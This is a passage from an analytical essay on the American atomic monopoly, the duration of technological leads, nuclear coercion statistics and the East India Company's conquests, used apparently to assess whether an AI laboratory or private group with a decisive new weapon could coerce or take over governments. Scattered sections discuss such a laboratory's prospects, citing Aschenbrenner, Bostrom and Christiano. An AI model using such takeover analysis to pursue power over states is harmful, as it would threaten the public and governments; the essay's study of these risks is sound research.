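In *Tempting Fate* (2019), Avey asks why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. His chapter on these years, *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, puts the American stockpile at two bombs in 1945 and 170 in 1949. His counts agree up to 1948 with the declassified figures that the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982.

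For most of this period, the American bombs were stored as components. James Abrahamson writes that the scientists who had assembled the wartime weapons went back to civilian jobs, leaving the armed forces in 1946 with nobody trained to replace them. That August the Army activated a unit to assemble the bombs, drawing on about sixty young engineering officers, none of whom had studied atomic energy. In their first major field exercise, in November 1947, they flew six partly assembled bombs to a base in Utah, finished assembling them there and handed them to a bomber group. The group dropped one, without its nuclear material, on a test range in California.

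According to Avey, a crew of 39 still needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb in 1948. By the middle of that year, all the teams together could prepare only two a day, so preparing the whole stockpile of 50 would have taken 25 days. By January 1949, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, there were six assembly teams and more than 120 aircraft that could carry the weapon. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, draws on Rosenberg's work to give figures of nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft for June 1950, ten months after the monopoly ended.

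The main source for how many bombs the planners thought they needed is *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), a study of the gap between American plans and means. The figures below are not all for the same month of each year, and sources give different aircraft figures for 1946 and 1947.

| Year | Bombs in stock | Assembly teams | Capable aircraft | What planners wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Wartime scientists | 15 | 123 to 466 bombs |
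| 1946 | 9 | First Army unit formed | 22 to 35 | Enough for 17 priority cities |
| 1947 | 13 | First major field exercise | 22 to 35 | 34 for a first attack, about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union |
| 1948 | 50 | Able to ready two bombs a day | About 35, rising from mid-year | At least 70 |
| 1949 | 170 | 6 in January | More than 120 in January | 147, later 220 for the first stage |

By 1949 the United States had more bombs than its current plan required, though the next plan required even more. Reaching 50 bombs had taken about 35 of the monopoly's 49 months. The country spent most of its lead time turning a proven design into a modest number of weapons, even though it was the richest in the world and already had the factories.

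Even after the United States had built atomic bombs, it would have had trouble delivering them. The B-29, the only aircraft able to carry the weapon until mid-1948, could not reach Soviet targets from the United States and return. It had to fly from overseas bases, but Battle found that the Cairo-Suez area had only one runway longer than 7,000 feet, and official reviewers rated the available British runways "inadequate for the B-29". The bombs were in the United States, and the cargo aircraft needed to move them abroad were busy supplying Berlin in 1948. Dingman notes that when the Korean War began in June 1950, there were still no nuclear-configured aircraft outside the continental United States.

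The crews were not ready either. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. Over 303 runs, the typical miss was 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy its target. LeMay dismissed the senior officers, explaining that there was no time to work out which of them were incompetent and which had only been unlucky.

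They also had little information about where to aim. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, according to Battle, and its target folders contained old and often inaccurate photographs. From 1946 the Air Force relied mainly on Project Wringer, which questioned German, Austrian and Japanese veterans about the country.

### What the gap meant for the war plans

In September 1945, when the United States had material for one or two bombs, Army Air Forces planners calculated that crippling the Soviet Union at the start of a war would take at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. They assumed that lost aircraft, faults and misses would leave only 48 per cent of the bombs effective. Groves thought the totals excessive because a city could stop functioning without being completely destroyed.

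Later plans were more specific. Broiler, a 1947 plan, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow, and repeating the attack if Soviet industry kept running. Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions. Few officers knew the true size of the stockpile. Broiler's planners counted on at least 100 bombs, but there were barely 50 in June 1948.

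American war planners did not expect a quick victory. Avey describes a Soviet army of about 175 divisions that could expand to 320 within thirty days of mobilisation. In March 1949 the British estimated that the Western powers could muster ten divisions in Europe and some extra brigades. American policymakers believed that Soviet forces could overrun all of continental Europe in about six months, and some analysts thought they could do it in two. Under the plans, Allied troops would therefore retreat at first while the bombing began. The United States would then mobilise its industry and manpower and eventually fight its way back onto the continent, much as it had in 1944.

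In May 1949 a committee of officers concluded that bombing seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not appreciably weaken the public's will to fight and might even strengthen it (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). In December the Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted their next plan, Offtackle, on the assumption that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Military evaluators then found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights Offtackle required, and expected it to lose half its bombers in a daylight raid. Holloway infers from the fragmentary Soviet evidence that Soviet planners pictured the war in much the same way.

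The Soviet Union had no nuclear second-strike capability during these years, but its army was a similar deterrent because it could take Western Europe, which the United States badly wanted to protect. To carry out a nuclear threat, Truman would have had to accept the loss of Paris and Brussels and a war lasting years.

### What the monopoly obtained

American leaders hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if the stalling went on he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov took a hard line. Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness", and Holloway attributes it to fear that any concession would look weak and invite more pressure.

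Talks on international control also failed. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all the world's atomic resources, including the American arsenal. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapon first and objected to inspections. Each government wanted the other to act first, and neither had reason to trust what would happen afterwards.

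The talks may have been hopeless anyway. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their book, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Stalin would stop at nothing to get his own bomb. They add that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that it would be political suicide, especially once the public learned of the atomic spies.

The monopoly did not visibly loosen Soviet control of eastern Europe. Communist parties tightened their hold on Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria during these years, and took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The United States had more success outside the area the Red Army held. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, Truman refused, and the Soviet military then forbade its ships and aircraft to go near the island of Hokkaido. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed date of 2 March 1946 but had left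 by May. Stalin also dropped a demand for a share in controlling the Turkish Straits. These retreats are consistent with fear of the bomb, but the United States also had the world's strongest navy, and Stalin cared much less about Iran than about Poland.

The most serious confrontation came over Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of occupied Germany. On 24 June 1948, while the Western powers were preparing to create a West German state, the Soviet Union cut the last land and water routes between the city's western sectors and the Western zones. The United States had nuclear weapons at the time, and the Soviet Union would not have its own for about another year.

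The United States and Britain supplied Berlin by air. In July 1948 the United States also announced the deployment of sixty B-29s to Britain, which many people took as a nuclear warning. The aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and Avey thinks the Soviets probably knew this. At the time, American statesmen doubted that the deployment had contributed directly to a settlement. Dingman writes that as their memories of the details faded, they came to believe such gestures worked, and Truman's administration repeated the move during the Korean War.

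In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade. He got a meeting of foreign ministers in return, but he did not stop the creation of West Germany, and he had to confirm Western rights of access to Berlin. The nuclear monopoly had not deterred the blockade, which failed mainly because of the airlift. At most, the bomb helped by discouraging Stalin from stopping the airlift by force.

Holloway argues that the bomb also gave the Americans the confidence to make security commitments, above all the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This was a substantial gain, but it came from reassuring allies rather than coercing an enemy.

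### Did Soviet leaders fear it?

The record so far may suggest that the monopoly gave the United States very little leverage. Some scholars go further and argue that it encouraged Stalin to run risks. Avey thinks they are confusing stubbornness with a willingness to escalate. In his view, the Soviet Union was difficult in negotiations but careful with force.

His best evidence is how Soviet forces behaved during the Berlin airlift. They did not jam the radars that guided it or seriously harass the aircraft, though they could have. Soviet officers kept working with Western officials in the centre that managed air traffic into the city. The Soviets also allowed a good deal of trade between the western sectors and the surrounding Soviet zone, without which the airlift would probably have failed. No one has found signs that the Soviet army in Germany was preparing to attack, although it was far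 stronger than the forces facing it.

Soviet leaders were also more worried in private than they admitted. Stalin told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power, and ordered a crash programme in a country devastated by war. Yet in 1946 he told an interviewer that atomic bombs were meant "to frighten those with weak nerves". The diplomat Andrei Gromyko recalled that the General Staff was alarmed at what even ten or fifteen American bombs could do to Soviet cities. The Politburo probably did not think the bomb was a bluff either, since on 30 June 1948, six days after the blockade began and before any B-29s reached Britain, it approved new air defences concentrated on Moscow.

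This shows that Soviet leaders were afraid, but the evidence that fear caused their restraint is weaker. Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that they considered an American nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin. Few Soviet documents are available, so he relies on the leaders' general views and on how well their conduct fits his theory. The Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States, having lost more than twenty million people a few years earlier. Stalin also expected the blockade to work without fighting, at least until the airlift got through the winter.

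The end of the monopoly provides a rough test of how much the American bomb had restrained Stalin. If it had been the main restraint, he should have become bolder once he had a bomb of his own. On 24 September 1949, less than four weeks after the Soviet test, the Politburo told the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung not to invade the South. Four months later Stalin agreed to help him. This change fits the prediction, but Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, which Stalin mentioned to Kim. The nuclear balance had also barely changed, since the Soviet Union had enough material for its second bomb only in November and for its third at the end of December.

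Holloway's conclusion that the American bomb made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise seems the most reasonable. The bomb probably helped deter Soviet aggression, but it may have made concessions harder to get, since Stalin refused them partly to show that the bomb did not frighten him.

### The war that some Americans wanted

The argument for preventive attack had unusual force in these years because the United States was stronger than it expected to be later. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, which reviews George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), lists the advocates Quester discusses, including Winston Churchill, Groves, LeMay, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and would have been prepared to carry out the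 threat, because he thought a one-sided nuclear war would be less terrible than the two-sided one that might come later.

The idea of striking first also reached the president through official channels. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific recommended that the United States revise its traditional view of aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. Gentile found that the Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to Truman with the paragraphs on this recommendation marked for his attention, and did not try to discredit them.

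Truman did not take up the idea of preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In August 1950, when the Soviet Union had had the bomb for about a year, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

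The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, considers several reasons why the United States did not exploit its monopoly and gives most weight to a strong moral aversion to starting wars. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less of a gambler than Hitler had been, which made waiting look safer. Quester, as Blackwell reports, similarly argued that a liberal democracy could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Quester also doubted that such a war would have solved the problem for good, because the knowledge of how to build the bomb would have survived and somebody would have had to police the world afterwards.

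The war plans suggest that military weakness, and not only moral aversion, kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union. Until 1949 it probably could not have won quickly, and it might have lost Western Europe in the attempt. After the bombing of German and Japanese cities, American leaders were not very squeamish about killing civilians in a war already under way, but they were more reluctant to start one. Because moral aversion and military weakness both discouraged an attack, it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

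The case for preventive war was also paradoxical, because the more dangerous its advocates believed the Soviet Union to be, the more bombs they had reason to want before threatening it. If it was that dangerous, a handful could not be enough, which was an argument for building hundreds and waiting. Someone who thought the Soviet Union was weak might have been willing to issue an ultimatum with nine bombs, but would have seen less need to do so. The United States had lost its monopoly by the time its arsenal was large enough to satisfy those who feared the Soviet Union.

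Anyone with a temporary lead, including a private group, could also delay using it until it was gone. The group's leaders would be better armed each month they waited, but they would not know when their rivals would catch up. American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by several years.

### How far one case can be stretched

Holloway notes that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. The monopoly therefore shows that owning the bomb did not by itself make Stalin give way over eastern Europe, but not how he would have responded to an ultimatum with a deadline.

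The United States was also a democracy tired of war. The Army Air Forces shrank from about 2.25 million people in August 1945 to about 300,000 by May 1947. Truman held down the defence budget even during the Berlin crisis, partly because he thought rearming might provoke the Soviets. A dictatorship with the same lead, or a small group whose members had joined to seize power, would not have had to explain itself to voters, and might have built more bombs and been readier to use them.

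The United States took 35 months to turn its lead into 50 usable bombs, which gave the Soviet Union time to respond. A weapon that its owner could copy in weeks would not give a rival that time. The Soviet Union also had a huge army, a vast territory and enough scientific talent to build its own bomb in four years. Most governments have none of these things, and some would presumably have given in to far less than the United States had in 1948.

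This period provides almost no evidence about a laboratory turning against its own government, because nobody tried. In the summer of 1945, scientists understood the bomb best, but the Army owned the material, guarded the sites and flew the aircraft. That July, the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated surrender terms. They sent it through official channels, and it did not reach Truman before the bombs fell.

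## Comparisons of other technological leads

The American lead in atomic bombs lasted 49 months and gained the United States rather little. Researchers cannot tell from one case whether another weapon or another owner would have done better, so they have also compared leads across many inventions, battles and crises.

### How long leads last

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to acquire. He chose technologies that the two governments thought important for military or symbolic reasons, so the list is not a representative sample of inventions. He describes the gaps between the two countries as very approximate.

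| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
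| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The median gap is 20 months, but the figures depend heavily on what counts as the same achievement. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb runs to a Soviet test in 1955. In August 1953, nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb that got some of its power from fusion. The one-month gap in human spaceflight is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and a 15-minute American flight that did not reach orbit. An American first orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin.

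Which country came first in intercontinental missiles depends on the measure. Bostrom puts the United States first because he counts deployed missiles. The essay *Are you really in a race?* gives the dates of the first successful tests, which were August 1957 for the Soviet Union and November 1958 for the United States. The Soviet Union's fifteen-month lead in testing had therefore become a small American lead in deployed missiles. Meanwhile, an official American report had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. According to a new intelligence estimate in 1961, the United States had observed only four Soviet missiles.

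All six technologies came from large government programmes in two countries that watched each other closely. Bostrom notes that spies and public information often helped the follower, and that just learning an invention works encourages others to try to build it. Without determined rivals, leads could last much longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans took about a thousand years to work out how to make porcelain.

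The lead over most countries can also be far longer than the lead over the closest rival. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in 1945, Britain in 1952, China in 1964 and North Korea in 2006, and most countries have never built one. A private group with a new weapon might therefore be decades ahead of a small country it wanted to control, but only months ahead of a great power that might defend it.

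Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may resemble AI more closely, because they need no new factories. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered its two best-known methods in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers working for the British government had known them since the early 1970s. Outsiders could not have measured that lead at the time. Any list of past leads will also omit those that are still secret.

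### Why some leads close and others last

A lead tends to last when rivals would have to spend heavily or reorganise themselves to copy it. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adopting a new way of fighting takes both money for the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz studied aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to be willing to reorganise around it. Carriers require a lot of money and a new kind of navy. Britain pioneered them after the First World War, but the United States and Japan were using them more effectively by the Second.

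A new laboratory might adopt a new weapon quickly because it has no established staff, like an army's cavalry officers, to oppose the change. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to judge how flexible they were. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli object that size would be a better measure, in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists. The two measures could lead to opposite conclusions about a young AI company with thousands of employees.

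*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become harder to copy, and compares attempts by two rising powers, Germany and China. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. It still caught up within three to five years, partly by drawing on its steel and chemical industries. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit their targets, against 2.3 per cent of German ones.

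China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with much more help from abroad. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. It recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace organisations and obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. It spent some $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. The fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. The Gillis judged it still inferior to the F-22, with weak engines and a shape that radar could detect too easily from the side and rear.

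One explanation for the difficulty of copying advanced weapons is that stolen plans leave out much of what engineers know. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's protection against radar. Engineers learn to deal with such problems by trial and error, and often cannot write down what they have learned. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only a fraction of the knowledge. Even the original builder can lose its skills. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and six years later an Air Force study found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of procuring 194 aircraft.

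If the Gillis are right, a laboratory with a complex weapon has less to fear from thieves, but it would also find the weapon very hard to build. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce needed less than a year to go from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine. The Gillis argue that civilian factories and skills no longer convert to weapons production like this, which would make it harder for a software company to become a military power. They also doubted that AI could replace the creativity and intuition of experienced designers, but they wrote long before today's systems existed. AI might now do much more of the design work, though a company would still have to test its engines.

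The Gillis' evidence has some gaps. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that they say little about the arms trade, and that companies which cooperate willingly may spread technology better than spies do. Their account of the J-20 also stops in 2018, and China has since fitted the jet with Chinese engines and built it in large numbers. A rival may not need to copy a weapon to counter it. The Gillis accept that countermeasures such as air defences can cancel an innovation's benefits, though without giving the defender the same capability.

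Other leads last because nobody else tries very hard to catch up. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) reports that only the United States operated stealth bombers for 27 years. In the LessWrong discussion *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead*, one contributor suggests that rivals never invested heavily in stealth, and that being far ahead can look like being "off on a weird tangent". Counting the years in which no one else did the same would also give NASA a fifty-year lead in sending people to the Moon. If only one company has a new kind of weapon, it may have made a breakthrough, or its rivals may have decided that the weapon was not worth having.

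China has invested heavily in stealth. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on a US Air Force analysis that concludes the Chinese give the technology too much credit. According to the analysis, American stealth aircraft succeeded because they were one part of a coordinated air campaign.

### Omdurman and the Gulf War

On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 under Herbert Kitchener fought some 50,000 Sudanese outside the city of Omdurman. The Sudanese served the Khalifa, who ruled the Mahdist Islamic state. Kitchener had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. About 11,000 of the Khalifa's soldiers died that day, compared with fewer than fifty of Kitchener's.

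The Gulf War of 1991 was almost as one-sided. An American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while estimates of Iraqi soldiers killed range from a few thousand to about 50,000. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the war to show that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be decisive, even against what was then the world's fourth-largest army. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a short time, which could give its owner a similar lead.

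Both results had other causes besides better weapons. The Khalifa sent his men across open ground in daylight, straight into the guns. Fifteen years earlier, the Mahdi's forces had destroyed an Egyptian army of around 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks, even though Hicks's army had modern rifles and artillery. Kitchener was much better prepared than Hicks. He spent more than two years on his advance and built a railway across the desert to supply it.

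In "Victory Misunderstood" (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle examined why the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 in the Gulf War. He argued that advanced technology alone could not explain this, because losses were also low among Marines with older tanks and thinly armoured vehicles. In his view, the coalition's technology was so devastating because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, put many of their tanks behind heaps of sand, which could not stop modern shells and showed American gunners where to aim. Its outposts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. In Biddle's computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided these errors, and also when the Americans lacked their most advanced equipment.

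Thomas Keaney, one of several critics who replied in the same journal in 1997, stressed how closely air and ground power had worked together. Weeks of bombing may have caused some of the poor performance that Biddle blamed on a lack of skill, in which case technology deserves more credit. But many Republican Guard crews stayed with their tanks and fought, and the bombing does not explain why they had built such bad defences.

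If Biddle is right, the value of a lead depends heavily on the opponent. A laboratory could not count on its own country's army to be as careless as Iraq's, although even good soldiers may make mistakes when they first meet an unfamiliar weapon. The coalition also had months to move hundreds of thousands of troops into place, which a group hiding from its host government could not do. Saddam Hussein still stayed in power for another twelve years, because the coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait.

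### What nuclear threats have achieved

A laboratory would presumably rather win by threats than by fighting. The best statistics on threats from the owner of a superior weapon concern nuclear states, and two studies from 2013 seem to contradict each other. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", compared compellent threats made by states with and without nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig, in "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve", studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and tested whether the side with the larger arsenal did better. Both studies controlled for other influences, such as the balance of conventional forces.

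| Study | Sample | What counts as success | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 threats, 1918 to 2001 | The target meets the demand without a war | 20% for nuclear states, 32% for others |
| Kroenig | 52 observations from 20 crises, 1945 to 2001 | The state achieves its aims in the crisis | 54% with the larger arsenal, 15% with the smaller |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as success. In Kroenig's data, a state can win a crisis by keeping what it already had, so successful deterrence counts. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands that the target met. They accept that nuclear weapons are very useful for deterrence, as Avey notes in *Tempting Fate*. If nuclear weapons helped states resist demands but not get their own demands met, both sets of results could be correct.

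Every state in Kroenig's sample had nuclear weapons, so his results concern the value of having more of them than an opponent. A laboratory with a unique weapon would be more like a nuclear state facing a non-nuclear one. Avey cites a study of crises between such states by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, who found that the nuclear side tended to prevail, and quickly. But they also counted the nuclear side as prevailing if its opponent merely dropped a demand.

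Neither study shows that nuclear weapons cause success or failure. Nuclear states may make harder demands or pick more stubborn targets, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's raw figures do not show that getting the bomb makes a state's threats less effective. In Kroenig's study, each crisis appears at least twice, once from each side, and the state with the larger arsenal accounts for only 26 observations. Reclassifying one of those 26 would change the success rate for states with larger arsenals by almost four percentage points.

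### States that defied a nuclear power

Non-nuclear states have often been willing to confront nuclear ones. Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen in which neither side had nuclear weapons. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, Vietnam fought China in 1979, and Iraq and Serbia ignored American threats in 1990 and 1999, respectively. Being the only side with nuclear weapons therefore often fails to prevent a war. The totals don't give the risk of war for a typical pair of states, because there have always been far more pairs in which neither state has nuclear weapons.

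Avey's explanation is that using a nuclear weapon can hurt the state that owns it. It may destroy the thing in dispute, harm friends and neutral countries, turn other governments against the user, or encourage them to build nuclear weapons of their own. The weaker side can therefore fight without provoking a nuclear attack, as long as it never threatens its opponent so badly that the opponent would accept these harms. This gives a militarily weak state more freedom to fight a nuclear power than a strong state has, because the weak state poses less of a danger.

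Egypt's attack on Israeli forces in October 1973, launched jointly with Syria, fits this explanation. Many people already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and at first planned to hold only a narrow strip that their air-defence missiles could cover. Their attack on this occupied territory did not threaten Israel's survival. Israel recovered and was winning by the time of the ceasefire, but Egypt later got Sinai back through a peace treaty.

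A government could defy a laboratory similarly, in small steps. It might send inspectors, then freeze a bank account, then cut off the electricity, and none of these steps would obviously make it worthwhile for the laboratory to destroy a city. Unlike Egypt, the government would probably want to eliminate its opponent. By Avey's logic, the laboratory would be most likely to use its weapon when the police were about to arrest everyone.

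### Threats that leave no record

All these statistics have a selection problem, because they count only threats that were made. A government that fears its neighbour may give way before the neighbour demands anything, and historians will then find no threat to count.

A state's success rate with threats can be a poor measure of its influence, because it omits disputes in which the other side gives way before any threat is made. Suppose that a greatly feared state has 100 disputes. The other side gives way without a threat in 60, and the state makes threats in the remaining 40, of which 8 succeed. Its recorded success rate is 20 per cent, although it gets its way in 68 disputes. A less feared state, also with 100 disputes, gets its way without a threat in only 10 and makes threats in the other 90, of which 29 succeed. Its recorded rate is 32 per cent, but it gets its way in only 39 disputes.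 The states are hypothetical, but their success rates match those of the real nuclear and non-nuclear challengers, respectively, in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data.

Nobody knows how many disputes end with one side conceding before the other makes a threat, so the bias could be small. It could also run the other way, because leaders may avoid making threats they expect to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are. A private group with a secret weapon, however, could not expect anyone to concede before it made a threat, so the recorded success rates might be a better guide to its prospects than to those of a nuclear state.

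### Private inventors usually sell

Nearly all the cases in this research are states. Horowitz's chapter on suicide terrorism is an exception, but it covers a cheap method that many groups could adopt. The companies that conquered territory in earlier centuries did not depend on sole possession of a new class of weapon.

Many private inventors have been the first to develop a technology, but they have tended to sell what they invented. Hiram Maxim built the first fully automatic machine gun in 1884 and founded a company that sold it to the British and other governments. He grew rich and was knighted, and British forces used the gun at Omdurman. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar point about Thomas Edison, who made a fortune from electricity without changing the balance of power.

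In a guest section of Katja Grace's post on Bostrom's chapter, Paul Christiano argues that a technology is more useful the more widely people use it, so a small group normally gains by selling or leasing it to everyone else. If the group kept the technology, the rest of the world would still do more research and would overtake the group. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion would need to become only 100 times more productive.

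One commenter thought this requirement too strong, because a group that controlled enough of the world's armies would not need to outproduce everyone else. Christiano made an exception for a sudden jump in capability, as he did in his remarks on confiscation. Without such a jump, a group that refused to sell its invention would also lose the income it needed to build the weapon in useful numbers.

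## Private forces that took or threatened states

An organisation that refuses to sell its advantage needs another way to pay for an army. The English East India Company found one in 1765, when it obtained the right to tax Bengal, and by 1815 it had about 250,000 soldiers. Few private organisations have defeated as many governments. Yet the British government gradually took control of the Company, which never used its army to resist.

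### A trading company that conquered India

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade in the Indian Ocean region. The political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call such organisations "company-states" in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (2020). Company-states were businesses with shareholders, but they could also raise troops, mint money and make their own laws abroad.

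The Company was militarily weak for its first 150 years. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Outsourcing Empire*, by Phillips and Sharman, it rarely had more than a thousand troops before 1750. It was formally subordinate to the Mughal emperor, and local rulers generally refused to let it build fortifications. Its armies started to grow in the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India, according to the National Army Museum.

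In June 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it with the help of the Royal Navy, and on 23 June 1757 he defeated the nawab's army near the village of Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the nawab had about 50,000. Fewer than 25 of Clive's men died. Clive had made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's senior commanders, and some of Bengal's richest bankers had joined the plot. Most of the nawab's army did not fight. The Company then made Mir Jafar nawab and charged him an enormous sum in return.

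Plassey was closer to a palace coup with foreign help than to a conquest. The Battle of Buxar in 1764 is better evidence of military strength, because this time the opposing army fought. About 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 men serving the Mughal emperor and his allies. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for a yearly payment. Clive expected a surplus of more than £1.6 million a year. The Company could now use Indian taxes to hire soldiers and take more territory, which it could also tax.

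### Weapons, drill, money and allies

Better training probably mattered more than better weapons in the Company's victories over much larger armies, though the National Army Museum credits both. Phillips and Sharman argue that until the 1800s Europeans could not count on having better arms on land than the people they invaded. In 1727 the West African kingdom of Dahomey easily expelled an English company from its fort at Whydah. The southern Indian state of Mysore had a weapon the Company lacked, an iron-cased war rocket, and in 1780 its army destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 men at Pollilur.

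Drill gave the Company an early advantage because its infantry could fire in volleys and hold their formation against cavalry. Indian rulers responded by hiring European officers and training battalions of their own. By 1803 the Company was still winning its battles against the Marathas, its strongest remaining rivals, but with heavy casualties.

The Company's finances were harder to copy. Many Indian states of the period were desperate for money to fight their wars, and several shrank or collapsed when it ran out. The Company had Bengal's taxes and could borrow from Indian bankers and London investors, so it could pay its soldiers regularly. This is one reason so many Indians served in its army.

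The East India Company also never had to fight all of India at once. The Mughal Empire had been breaking up for decades, and its successor states were fighting each other. When the Company finally conquered Mysore in 1799, troops from Hyderabad, another Indian state, marched with it. British regular soldiers and warships had helped the Company take power in Bengal, and the Royal Navy stopped France from cutting it off from Britain.

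The East India Company's money and its divided opponents seem to explain more of its success than its weapons do. Other companies had European weapons but lacked its other advantages, and they struggled. Spanish soldiers helped drive the Company of Scotland out of Panama. The Dutch West India Company failed to conquer Brazil, where 200,000 Portuguese settlers already lived. Six in ten of the men England's Royal African Company sent to Africa died in their first year. Phillips and Sharman call their book "a comparative study of the failure of company-states".

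### How Parliament took control

In 1815, at the end of the war against Napoleon, the British army was about as large as the East India Company's. The British army then shrank to roughly 100,000 men, so for some years the Company had more than twice as many soldiers as the government that had chartered it.

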